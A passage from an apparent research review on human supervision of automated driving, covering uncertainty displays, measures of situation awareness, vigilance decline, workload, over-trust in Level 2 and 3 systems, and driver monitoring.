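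People with the heartbeat took over more safely. Their minimum time to collision averaged 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others, and they swerved less sharply. They did not respond significantly faster, so they were probably safer because they were better prepared. As the fog thickened, they looked more at the road and less at the tablet, and their trust varied with the visibility. The other group's gaze and trust hardly changed.

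The heartbeat also had drawbacks. People spent 12% of the time before the takeover request looking at it, reported more effort and found fewer targets even in clear air. Kunze and colleagues suggest a display that people can notice from the corner of their eye. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) points out that an abstract symbol may also hide what the car is uncertain about. A designer can instead show the uncertainty on the object or path concerned. *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning* cites research in which changing the hue of the planned path worked particularly well.

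The effect on trust depends on the design. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments* contrasts two earlier experiments, one in which a simple human-like symbol of uncertainty raised trust and another in which a set of bars lowered it. According to Kunze and colleagues, drivers with the bars looked away from the road for longer and still took over faster. This is a good result at Level 3, but at Level 2 a driver who looks away for longer could miss her only chance to see a silent failure.

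A display of the car's sensor status also helped drivers in *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers’ Behaviour*, a Level 3 study by Large, Burnett and colleagues. In the study, 49 drivers made the same commute on five consecutive days, with an emergency takeover request on the fourth. Drivers who could see the sensors' status, shown as green, amber or red, had their eyes on the road and a hand on the wheel 2.1 seconds sooner in the emergency. However, the status turned red when the request came, so the display may have worked partly as a second alarm. The display did not lead drivers to check their mirrors more often, but an instruction to check for hazards did. Of the drivers given that instruction, 36.4% checked the side mirrors. Of those told only to resume control, 3.7% checked the left mirror and none checked the right.

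Other studies rely on people's ratings, which don't show whether a driver would catch an error. In an online study of 60 people, *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, 2025) found that participants felt better prepared for a takeover request when they got an early alert about uncertainty. Jansen, Colley and colleagues showed 50 people driving videos with uncertainty displays over three days and measured perceived safety, trust and mental load.

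More importantly, the cars in the Kunze and Large experiments alerted drivers to their failures. The heartbeat was also accurate because the researchers set it to follow the fog. A real car has to estimate its own uncertainty, and if its estimate is low when it makes an error, the heartbeat stays at 50. A driver who has learned to look up only when the heartbeat quickens could then do worse than a driver with no display.

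### Measuring situation awareness

Researchers measure awareness in several ways, and the results often disagree. In a freeze probe, they stop the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask what was happening. This is the most objective method because they can mark the answers right or wrong. In Kunze and colleagues' experiment, people with the heartbeat display answered more questions correctly. But a freeze probe also tests memory, its questions may teach people what to watch for, and researchers can't use it on real roads. To reduce the disruption, Kunze and colleagues asked their questions midway through the drive, in a scene that matched the later takeover scene but lacked the stopped vehicle.

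An eye tracker can record where a driver looked without interrupting her, but it can't show what she understood. Gaze data alone would have missed the supervisors' delay in the Leeds study.

Questionnaires are the easiest method and probably the least reliable. Large and colleagues asked drivers to rate the demands of the situation, the attention they had available and how well they understood the situation. Over the five days, ratings of understanding rose, while the share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from about a third to less than a fifth. Large and colleagues think the drivers were becoming familiar with the automated car, not more aware of the traffic. Trust kept rising, even after the emergency.

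Wang and colleagues also looked for a measure of awareness in brain activity. Drivers who reported greater awareness had weaker parietal alpha, a brain rhythm that usually weakens when people pay visual attention. However, the model that included this link explained only about 5% of the variation in the rhythm, far too little to judge an individual driver's awareness.

### The objection from hindsight

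Some researchers think situation awareness explains failures only in hindsight. The psychologist John Flach warned in 1995 that the reasoning can be circular. Investigators conclude that an operator lost awareness because she responded wrongly, and then explain the wrong response by her loss of awareness. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a similar criticism in 2004. An investigator who knows about the lorry can easily list everything the driver should have noticed, but this does not explain why those things did not stand out to her at the time.

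Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that awareness is separate from performance and that researchers can measure it against the true state of the world. A driver may know what is happening and still brake too late, or may be unaware of a hazard and avoid it by luck. Claims about awareness aren't circular, because measurement can show them to be false.

The reply works for freeze probes, since people answer the questions before anyone knows how they will handle the failure. It is much weaker for ratings given afterwards. Wang and colleagues had drivers rate their awareness after the drivers knew whether they had taken over, and they acknowledge that knowing the outcome may have influenced the ratings. Drivers who had just caught an error may have concluded that they must have been aware. The display could then appear to improve takeover by raising awareness,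 when successful takeovers were partly what raised the awareness ratings.

A designer can avoid the circle by writing down in advance what the driver must know about each failure, and by when. When the car approaches the stopped lorry at 80 km/h, the driver should know at least 82 m before reaching it that the car does not plan to brake. An assessor can freeze some trials at that point to ask drivers what the car will do, and let others run to see whether drivers brake in time. If a display improves drivers' answers but not their braking, they need something other than more information.

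## Keeping workload within a range where people notice errors

A display can't help a driver whose attention has drifted or who is too busy to look at it. Attention tends to drift during long, uneventful periods of monitoring, and the driver's workload then jumps when the automation fails.

An average workload score hides periods when the driver has too little or too much to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver uses 15% of her mental capacity for 39 minutes and 95% in the one minute when the car drifts towards a barrier. Her average is 17%, which looks comfortable. If she instead spends half the trip at 10% and half at 90%, her average is 50%, although her workload was never near that level. The designer needs to know how workload changes during a trip and whether drivers still notice errors at each stage.

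### Watching for 40 minutes

*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) reports an experiment in which participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards. By the end, they detected about 30% fewer hazards than at the start and reacted more slowly. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful.

Such a decline has two main explanations. One is underload, in which watching is so dull that people disengage. The other is overload, in which constant looking and judging use up attention faster than it recovers. Making the task harder should worsen detection if overload is the cause, but might improve it if underload is.

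The same researchers tested this in 2019 with 60 drivers, in an experiment that Rice University summarised. The simulated car drove itself through fog past vehicles waiting at junctions, and each vehicle was visible for about a third of a second. About one in 19 stuck out 38 cm into the lane, and drivers had to press a button when they saw one that did. A vehicle appeared every four seconds for some drivers and every two for others. The vehicles either alternated predictably between left and right or appeared on either side at random.

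Drivers detected fewer hazards when vehicles came faster or from unpredictable sides. Accuracy fell by 7% to 21% over the drive, and even in the first ten minutes it was about 88% at best. Greenlee and his colleagues took this as evidence of overload. If overload were the cause, however, accuracy should have declined more steeply in the harder conditions, and the difference was not significant. Even the easiest condition required a judgement every four seconds, which is far busier than an empty motorway, so the experiment can't rule out boredom as the problem on a quiet road. *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, another simulator study, points to monotony as a cause.

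A later experiment, reported in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024), added the missing comparison with manual driving. Overall, drivers detected hazards about equally well in both modes, but performance declined more steeply under Level 2, which a comparison of averages alone would have missed. According to *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024), manual drivers' performance did not change over time, while drivers supervising the automation raised more false alarms and became worse at telling hazards from safely stopped vehicles.

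### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Hazards in these experiments were far more common than dangerous automation errors are on the road. Even in the slower version of the 2019 experiment, a hazard appeared every 75 seconds on average, while a driver using Level 2 automation may go years without encountering a dangerous error.

Even when people are not tired, they miss rare targets more often than common ones, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for tools, a task modelled on baggage screening. Searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything give up each search sooner and want more evidence before they report a target.

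Testing of the effect in driving has been limited. Anna Kosovicheva, Jeremy Wolfe and Benjamin Wolfe found that people watching short dashcam clips missed more hazards when hazards were rare. But the viewers were not supervising a car, and a "rare" hazard in a laboratory still appears several times in a session. Nobody knows how high the miss rate climbs when errors are years apart, and extrapolating that far from laboratory results would be guesswork.

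The effect may also explain part of the decline in the 2019 experiment. In the practice drive, 10% of the vehicles were dangerous, compared with about 5% in the real one. Drivers may have begun by pressing the button too readily and then become more cautious about pressing it, which would reduce both hits and false alarms. Both did fall, but drivers also became worse at distinguishing dangerous vehicles from safe ones, which pressing the button less readily can't explain.

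### Evidence from real roads

Studies on public roads are more reassuring. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (2023), Strayer, Cooper and colleagues tested 30 people who had never used Level 2 automation. They did the study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US charity. Participants drove on two motorways near Salt Lake City, with and without automation, then commuted in the car for six to eight weeks and repeated the test.

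The tests used the detection response task, in which a device on the driver's arm buzzed every three to five seconds and she pressed a button as soon as she felt it. The task is based on the assumption that drivers respond more slowly to the buzz when driving takes more of their attention. The table shows mean response times in milliseconds.

| Road and session | By hand | Level 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
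| Straight motorway, first test | 431 | 476 | 45 |
| Straight motorway, after 6 to 8 weeks | 419 | 439 | 20 |
| Mountain motorway, first test | 435 | 483 | 48 |
| Mountain motorway, after 6 to 8 weeks | 434 | 479 | 45 |

Strayer and colleagues conclude that drivers may have paid more attention to the road when supervising the automation than when driving by hand. On the straight motorway, the gap between the two modes more than halved after weeks of practice, which they interpret as a drop in attention. Recordings of the drivers' brain activity showed no difference between the modes.

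Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, analysed video from the weeks of commuting. Drivers had to leave the automation off one day a week for comparison. On other days they used it for over 70% of their motorway driving, but less in demanding conditions. They showed no more signs of fatigue with it on, and the only distraction that increased was listening to the radio. But the car's warnings, which often mean that a driver has looked away or let go of the wheel, became more frequent over the weeks.

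*Acclimatizing to automation*, by Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues, reports a British study in which nine trained drivers followed another car along motorways in a Tesla on Autopilot, for two drives of about 32 minutes. They rated their workload at 21% after the first drive and 16% after the second. On one of the drives, they also had to press a button at every bridge. They caught 88% of the bridges, though one driver caught only 47%.

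*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), the largest review, combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no overall difference in workload between manual and Level 2 driving. Drivers looked away from the road more under Level 2, by about half a standard deviation. Results on changes over time conflict. In three of the studies, response times on a detection task increased faster during Level 2 driving than during manual driving, but two others found signs that workload fell as the automated drive went on.

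### What could reconcile the two

The laboratory drivers in the 2019 experiment rated their workload significantly above the midpoint of the scale, while the Tesla drivers averaged 19%. Hard visual judgements every few seconds may exhaust people in a way that following a car on a motorway does not.

Drivers on the road also have more freedom. Greenlee and his colleagues took away participants' phones and watches and gave them nothing to do but monitor. A commuter can put the radio on, or switch the automation off when she gets bored or the traffic gets difficult. Vasta and Biondi describe a study in which Level 2 reduced workload when researchers told drivers to use it, but not when drivers chose for themselves. Participants in the road studies may also have been unusually alert because an experimenter or safety driver sat in the car during the Salt Lake City tests and the Tesla drives.

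The road studies measured responses to a buzz, visible signs of tiredness, and the detection of bridges that came about every 40 seconds, but not how often drivers miss a silent failure. They are good evidence that commuters don't routinely nod off under Level 2, but weak evidence that they would notice their car following an old lane marking. The laboratory experiments measured misses directly, but the hazards were too frequent and the scenes too bare to be realistic. Until a study tests rare errors on realistic roads, designers should assume that detection declines with time but not rely on the 30% figure.

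### What each workload measure misses

A driver may respond slowly to the buzz in the detection response task because she is concentrating hard on the road, or because she is underloaded and has disengaged. Vasta and Biondi therefore advise against using the task alone. Biondi, Lohani and colleagues (2018) found slower responses to a similar task in a Tesla on Autopilot, together with lower physiological activation, which fits disengagement better. The 45 milliseconds on the straight motorway near Salt Lake City could have either cause. A buzz every few seconds also breaks up the monotony, so the task is a poor way to study long periods of quiet monitoring.

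Most of the workload percentages above come from the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire people fill out after a drive to rate its mental, physical and time demands, their effort, their frustration and how well they did. It is easy to administer, but it gives one score for the whole drive and depends on people noticing their own state. In the 2019 experiment, drivers in the easy and hard conditions gave similar ratings although their detection rates differed. They may not have known that the harder task was causing them to miss more. Averages also hide wide variation between people, with the Tesla drivers' individual scores ranging from 3% to 46%.

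Physiological signals, such as heart rate, pupil size and brain rhythms, can track a driver continuously without adding a task. But they also respond to things other than workload. Heart rate fell from 71 to 66 beats a minute between the two Tesla drives, which could reflect lower workload or just growing familiarity with the car. A measure based on heartbeat rhythm barely changed, and Heikoop and colleagues suggest that posture or vibration may have interfered with it. The brain recordings in Salt Lake City differed between driving and sitting in a parked car, but they may have been too coarse to separate manual from automated driving.

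None of these workload measures has a known safe range, so a designer can't aim for a score of 40%, say, and assume that drivers will notice errors. It is better to count missed errors in ten-minute blocks and use the workload measures to work out why misses increase. If heart rate and brain activity suggest drowsiness, the driver probably needs more to do, while signs of strain suggest she needs less.

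### Limits on continuous supervision

A time limit would have to be short to help much. In the 2019 experiment, detection fell after the first ten minutes and then changed little. Heikoop and colleagues cite a review that found at least half of the eventual loss happens within 15 minutes. They also note that the average car trip in Europe and the US lasts 20 to 30 minutes. A 30-minute limit would therefore not affect most trips, and on longer ones it would take effect after most of the decline.

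Limiting monitoring to 10 or 15 minutes at a time would interrupt a long motorway trip several times an hour, and each interruption adds a handover that could go wrong. Greenlee and his colleagues suggested enforced rest breaks but did not test them. Employers can build breaks into the shifts of paid operators. In a private car, the system would have to enforce the limit by giving notice and handing over on an easy stretch of road.

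The right limit also depends on how tired the driver is. *Effects of partially automated driving on the development of driver sleepiness*, a study of 89 drivers on a Swedish motorway, found that driving at night after too little sleep made people much sleepier, while automation had only a slight effect. A limit that suits a rested driver during the day could be far too long for a tired one at night, so the car should shorten it at night or when it detects drowsiness.

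### Periods of manual driving

Driving by hand for a while can serve as a break from supervising, because detection held up over time in Greenlee's manual drives. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness relative to manually controlled driving* found that people who had kept to their usual sleep schedules were sleepier when supervising than when driving. While supervising, they also reacted more slowly, had more lapses of attention and slipped into sleep more often.

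Some of these effects continued after the automated drive, so a driver who takes over for a break from automation may still be drowsy. The car should therefore schedule periods of manual driving before the driver gets tired, and keep emergency braking on throughout. Neither study tested whether ten minutes of manual driving restores a driver's ability to notice errors afterwards, so an assessor would have to check this.

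When drivers can choose when to use the automation, they do much of their manual driving on demanding roads. Cooper and colleagues found that people tended to use the automation when demand was low, which is also when they were most at risk of fatigue. Periods of manual driving on quiet roads would do more to break up the monotony, but those are the roads where drivers most want the automation. Some will resent the interruption and may turn the whole system off. Manual driving also serves as practice, which may partly make up for these drawbacks.

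### Giving the driver something else to do

Occasional questions can keep a supervisor alert. In *Boring but Demanding*, Mishler and Chen had 117 people watch a 45-minute video of automated driving and press a key whenever an oncoming car crossed the centre line. Of the 1,350 oncoming cars, 68 did. One group answered eight spoken general-knowledge questions during the video, such as whether January is the first month of the year. A second group answered eight questions about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55 mph, and a third group was asked no questions.

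The general-knowledge group detected 98.0% of the hazards, missing about 1.4 per person, while each of the other groups detected about 94.5%, missing about 3.7 per person. The questions did not stop responses from slowing over time. Mishler and Chen think the road questions failed to help because people had to look around for the answer, which competed with watching the oncoming cars. They conclude that both boredom and overload contribute to the decline.

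The researchers never asked a question while a hazard was present, but a car can't guarantee this when the automation fails silently. The novelty of the questions may also wear off after months. Any questions a designer uses should be spoken, short and several minutes apart, and the driver should be able to ignore them.

Without such a task, drivers may not use their spare attention to supervise the automation. Eddine and colleagues had 27 people drive a simulator for ten minutes by hand and ten with automation, then gave them a surprise memory test. Participants were more likely to look at roadside billboards when the automation was on, and more likely to recognise those billboards afterwards. Allowing Level 2 drivers to read or watch videos would make this worse, since both take their eyes off the road.

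At Level 3, the driver may watch a film or play a game, for example, and such activities can keep her awake. But they can delay a takeover, because she first has to put down whatever she is holding. Using the car's own screen avoids some of this delay, because the car can stop the film or game when it issues a takeover request.

### Fewer non-urgent messages

Service reminders, incoming texts and suggested charging stops all add to workload, but the evidence for cutting them is mostly indirect. Drivers missed more hazards when they had more vehicles to inspect, and the listening task in the Leeds steering experiment made late takeovers more likely. However, *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, a study of brain activity, suggests that messages can help drivers pay attention during partial automation.

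The same message might rouse a bored driver but distract a busy one, so the car could hold non-urgent messages during lane changes, in heavy traffic and near road works, and deliver them on quiet stretches. It would need to estimate how demanding the road is, perhaps from the car's speed, the number of nearby vehicles and whether the wipers are on. Because the estimate will sometimes be wrong, the car should deliver anything the driver needs for safety immediately.

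### Staged handover

A staged handover spreads the jump in demand over more time. The driver needs this because she may not drive competently as soon as she takes the wheel. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that people took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after a period of automation. Pipkorn and colleagues note that longer periods of automation seem to produce worse after-effects in simulators, though they question how far this applies to real driving.

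At 120 km/h, a car travels about 1.3 km in 40 seconds. For a planned handover, such as at a motorway exit, the car could prompt the driver to look up a minute beforehand, then to put her hands on the wheel and steer with assistance, and then give her full control. This takes longer than a single request, and while she shares control with the car, she may be unsure which part of the driving is hers unless the display makes it clear.

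A silent failure leaves no time to hand over control in stages, but the car can still avoid adding to the driver's workload. If the driver grabs the wheel to correct a drift, speed control and emergency braking should stay on so that she only has to handle the steering at first. If she also brakes, speed control should disengage immediately, because she may have seen something the car has not detected.

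## Preventing over-trust and automation bias

An alert driver with time to act may still not correct an error because she expects the car to handle it. She learns what to expect mostly by driving, and she learns little about rare failures from ordinary driving.

### How trust builds

A driver who sees no dangerous errors for a year has good reason to trust her car more, but she may still be unable to distinguish between error rates that differ a hundredfold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her car makes a dangerous error once in 50 hours, once in 5,000 or once in 500,000, and she doesn't know which. The chance of driving 200 hours, about a year of commuting, without seeing an error is 2% at the first rate, 96% at the second and almost 100% at the third. She can reasonably rule out the first rate. But if she began by thinking the other two equally likely, she should now give the lowest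 rate a probability of only 51%.

Those hours may also not have included the situations that the system cannot handle. In a 2012 simulator experiment by Makoto Itoh, some drivers expected adaptive cruise control to brake for a vehicle that had already stopped, which it could not do. *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021) reports that Itoh linked this mistake to the many times the drivers had watched the system brake for vehicles that were still coming to a stop.

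Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. It has to match in each kind of situation, because a driver who believes her car can handle 99.9% of what it encounters may be right overall but badly overestimate how well it handles stopped vehicles.

### Drivers who crashed while looking at the obstacle

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied how drivers respond to an obstacle after 30 minutes of near-perfect automation. They ran three experiments on a Swedish test track with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. The test car followed another car at up to 70 km/h on an otherwise empty road. Then the lead car swerved to reveal an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead. Drivers could also glimpse the obstacle from a bend more than ten seconds before reaching it. Pipkorn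 and colleagues drew their hands-on comparison from 76 of these drivers.

In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 people that the car could drive itself for the whole trip but that they should supervise it. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, one of them for almost 40 seconds. Another person was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one person had started steering by the time the car braked by itself, two seconds before impact.

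The second experiment added reminders and a two-page manual that stressed the driver's responsibility. A message appeared when the driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds, and if she kept looking away, the icon turned red and the car slowed gently. No driver in this experiment looked away for more than eight seconds. But the car no longer braked for the obstacle, and 5 of the 16 drivers hit the bag even though they had watched the road throughout the last five seconds.

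Up to two weeks before the third experiment, 60 people took a half-hour class on the system's limits, including its failure to detect objects on the road. The class explained that the driver would have to brake or steer around these objects. Half the participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel and got a reminder if they let go for five seconds. Sixteen people crashed, including nine who had to keep their hands on the wheel.

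Altogether, 21 (28%) of the 76 drivers whose car did not brake hit the obstacle. Of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One participant said they trusted the car "because the car had acted error-free during the drive thus far".

The drivers used up most of their available time waiting to see what the car would do. At 70 km/h, a car travels 58 m in three seconds and needs about 24 m to stop under full braking on a dry road, so the driver must start braking within 1.8 seconds. Waiting for one second uses more than half of that time, although a driver who swerves instead can start a little later.

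These crashes probably include cases of both over-trust and automation bias. Drivers who believed the car could avoid a rubbish bag over-trusted it. Others may have remembered from the class that it couldn't, but gave more weight to its steady driving than to what they could see.

The results show that eye monitoring, a hands-on requirement and clear instructions are not enough, even in combination, but these measures may still be useful. The reminders eliminated the longest glances, and looking away was still associated with crashing. In the third experiment, six of the 16 drivers who crashed had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who did not.

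The 28% is a poor estimate of what would happen on a public road. Participants knew they were in a study, with test leaders in the back seat, and some said that hitting the bag probably wouldn't have been dangerous. The study also had no comparison group driving by hand. However, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) reports that nobody crashed in the same event when the car had issued a takeover request beforehand, so drivers who know they are in charge can evidently avoid the obstacle.

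### Who crashed

Pipkorn and colleagues later grouped the 76 drivers by how much they said they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. Trust was high for 46 drivers, low for 26 and intermediate for four. Almost half of the high-trust group (21 drivers) crashed, and none of the other drivers did.

High-trust drivers noticed something odd about as early as low-trust drivers but waited longer to steer. Both groups typically first showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle, but high-trust drivers typically began steering only 1.1 seconds before it, compared with 1.9 seconds for low-trust drivers. This fits the finding that requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how soon they steered.

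Drivers rated their trust after the event, so the ratings may partly reflect what had just happened. Someone who swerved around a bag has good reason to give the car a low score, while someone who hit it may cite trust to explain the crash. The association doesn't prove that trust caused the crashes. Asking drivers about trust also wouldn't identify the ones who will crash, since 25 of the high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle. Where drivers looked earlier in the drive may be a better guide, because most of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road.

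### Four weeks with partial automation

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, worked with MIT to study volunteers near Boston who used a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, as their own car for four weeks. The researchers later found errors in how they had coded the video and recalculated the results. According to the correction notice on IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), the ten drivers it covers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

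The later paper *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) includes a new analysis of the same ten drivers, which suggests a different reading of the second figure. In the last two weeks, the odds of having both hands off the wheel were 17 times higher with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. The increase over time was a factor of about 9.6 (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 33). The threefold rise in distraction has an interval from just under 1 to 11, so it could be due to chance.

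The intervals are wide because there was so little driving to analyse. Usable video from motorway-type roads in the last two weeks included only about an hour of Pilot Assist use across all ten drivers. They had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that hour, or roughly four minutes, and one or two drivers could have accounted for most of that time.

Reagan and colleagues studied two more groups. The table shows the share of time drivers in each group spent on distractions involving their eyes and hands, such as holding a phone, eating or adjusting the car's controls.

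| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Total Pilot Assist use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 2.6 hours |
| Second ten | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 3.0 hours |
| Final nine | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 25.9 hours |

Drivers in the first two groups were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving by hand, and later more distracted, as one would expect if trust builds with experience. The final group was distracted with Pilot Assist from the start. Its training had emphasised the system's benefits, while the other groups had heard more about the system's limits. But the final group also had newer software and did far more motorway driving, so the training may not be the reason.

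These results conflict with those from Utah, where Cooper and colleagues found that listening to the radio was the only distraction that increased with automation. How much drivers relax probably depends on the car, the roads and the people. Neither study measured whether relaxed drivers missed more errors.

*Do you trust me?* offers more recent but hard-to-interpret evidence from public roads. Participants had spent a couple of hours in a car that an experimenter secretly steered from the back seat. When the car then swerved to avoid a suddenly revealed hazard, most did not intervene, which the researchers took as a sign of trust. But the car was handling the hazard, so not intervening may have been the right decision.

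### Names, marketing and training

A name or advertisement that promises too much could give drivers false expectations before they first use a system. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in Virginia by Russell and colleagues. Half of the 96 participants drove a Level 2 car with a more capable steering system, and half drove one with a less capable system. Within each half, some participants learned that the system would handle most curves and rarely need help, while others learned that it might struggle with curves.

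Participants drove 36 miles on public roads, then did laps of a test track, sometimes while texting or watching a video. On the seventh of 12 half-lap runs, either the car drifted over the lane line or the vehicle ahead swerved away to reveal a much slower one. There was no warning in either case.

People who had heard the more favourable description had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time on public roads, whichever system they had. The same was true just before the surprise, though both results only just reached statistical significance. The description had no significant effect on how quickly people dealt with the surprise. Several drivers watched the slower vehicle without braking, saying that they wanted to "see what the car would do". The cruise control then slowed the car, which rewarded them for waiting.

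Manufacturers should insist on accurate names and honest advertising, which cost little and may keep drivers' hands on the wheel for longer. But the experiment tested a description, not a brand name, and it gives designers no reason to assume that better wording will make drivers respond sooner.

Detailed training about the car's limits does not always prevent over-trust. More than a quarter of the drivers in Victor and colleagues' third experiment crashed despite a class that covered almost exactly the situation they met. The researchers suggest that seeing the car perform well can override what drivers learned beforehand. Correct beliefs may not be enough either. In Lee and colleagues' Leeds study, drivers knew that their car could not detect hazards, but they still acted later and came closer to a collision when supervising it.

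Training might work better if it taught drivers what to do as well as what the system can't do. One possible rule is to brake or steer whenever something is in the lane and the car isn't already slowing. At 70 km/h, a car that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 63 m to stop, but the obstacle on the test track came fully into view less than 60 m ahead. A driver who had practised the rule would have had no reason to wait. Drivers following it would sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the rule needs testing on drivers who aren't expecting a failure.

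### Letting drivers experience a failure

Seeing the car fail gives a driver better evidence than any manual can. In the Virginia study, the odds that people kept their hands off the wheel most of the time fell by half after the surprise. The share of time they spent looking away from the road also fell, by about 3 percentage points overall and 8 points when they had a video to watch. But their trust ratings did not change significantly after the surprise, and they rose over the study as a whole. Only five half-lap runs remained, with no second surprise, so the study can't show how long the caution lasted or whether it made drivers respond faster.

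Victor and colleagues' second experiment included two failures. Fifteen minutes before the drivers reached the rubbish bag, the car drifted slowly into the next lane. Six of the 16 drivers did not intervene, and five of the 16 later hit the bag. The researchers suggest that experience with one kind of failure may not carry over to another, or that trust may recover within 15 minutes. The drift may also have taught drivers that they didn't need to intervene, since the car steered itself back after 8 to 18 seconds if they did nothing.

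A demonstration should therefore show the driver the consequences of waiting, and should cover each important type of failure. A simulator or a closed track with soft obstacles is suitable, but a car should never stage a dangerous error on a public road. Buyers would probably need refreshers too, because they have more reason to relax with each uneventful month.

### Showing confidence and making limits felt

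Information about the car's confidence can calibrate drivers' trust from moment to moment, as Kunze and colleagues' heartbeat display did in fog, but not if the car reports high confidence when it is wrong. Assessors should therefore check how often the car makes errors when it reports high confidence, and designers should not suggest that drivers can stop checking when confidence is high.

How the car drives also affects trust. Several drivers who crashed on the test track said they had trusted the car because it held its lane and distance so steadily. They had taken its good lane-keeping as evidence that it could avoid obstacles. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers would steer more often and trust the system less if it kept its lane less precisely.

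Carmakers tend to move in the opposite direction. According to Reagan and colleagues, a 2017 update to Pilot Assist kept the steering active in places where it had previously cut out, such as tunnels and some curves. The group that drove after the update was not clearly more distracted in the first two weeks than the original group, but the groups were too small to settle the question.

One way to discourage over-trust is to make the car's help depend on the driver's involvement. For example, the car could steer smoothly only while the driver also steers, and leave her to decide when to overtake. This is better than making the steering deliberately sloppy, which adds errors and annoys drivers into switching the system off. Victor and colleagues similarly argue that automation should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that she leads and the car assists. Shared control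 is one way to make those roles clear, though they did not test it.

### Is it fair to call this complacency?

Some researchers object that calling operators "complacent" blames them for behaving sensibly. Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, argued in the early 2000s that an operator who rarely checks a reliable system may be dividing her attention well, and that nobody can call her complacent without first working out how often she should have checked.

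A simple model shows what this involves. Suppose that one look at the road is enough to catch and correct any error currently within its time budget. A look is then worth making if

error rate × time budget × harm avoided > cost of the look.

If an automated driving system makes one dangerous error every 5,000 hours and the driver has five seconds to respond, the chance that a given look will catch an error is one in 3.6 million. A fatal crash is bad enough to justify a glance even at those odds, but the driver doesn't know the odds, and on average she would look millions of times before catching an error. It is understandable that her attention drifts when she keeps looking and finding nothing.

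In this model, if looking is worthwhile at all, the driver should look at least once every five seconds, because a longer gap would let some errors come and go unseen. The best interval depends on the time budget, while reliability affects only whether looking is worth the effort. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* similarly found that the best checking strategy in a flight simulation did not depend on how reliable the automation was. The paper also applied its model to earlier experimental data and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the ideal but improved over time, whereas complacency should have made them worse.

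The objection is persuasive for drivers who look away, but it explains the test-track crashes less well. Most of those drivers were checking, and they saw the obstacle but waited, even though braking or steering unnecessarily would have had very little downside for them.

The main consequence for designers is that they need to specify and test how often drivers must check the automation. If a failure has a three-second time budget, the driver has to look at least every three seconds while the automation is on, and each look has to leave enough time to act. If drivers can't keep that up for a whole trip, asking them to be more diligent won't meet the requirement, so the designer should assign the failure to a machine monitor or lengthen the time budget.

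## Checking whether the driver is paying attention

If a design relies on a driver to look at the road every few seconds, the car needs to detect when she stops. A driver monitoring system tracks her hands, head or eyes and alerts her when she seems to have stopped supervising. It can measure roughly where she is looking, but not whether she understands what she sees. In 2024, two cars with working driver monitoring hit stationary vehicles at motorway speed while their drivers did nothing.

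### From the camera to the alert

The simplest systems measure torque, the twisting force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. Torque shows that someone is holding the wheel but not where they are looking, and occasional contact may be enough to keep the automation on. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, mentions an earlier crash in Florida. Tesla's Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of that trip and detected torque from the driver for a total of 25 seconds.

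Many newer cars also use a camera. In the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, the model in both 2024 crashes, it sits on the steering column and films the driver's face. Software estimates her head position and gaze direction, then assigns her gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument panel, the central screen or a footwell. She counts as attentive only when her gaze is on the windscreen, and a timer starts when she looks away.

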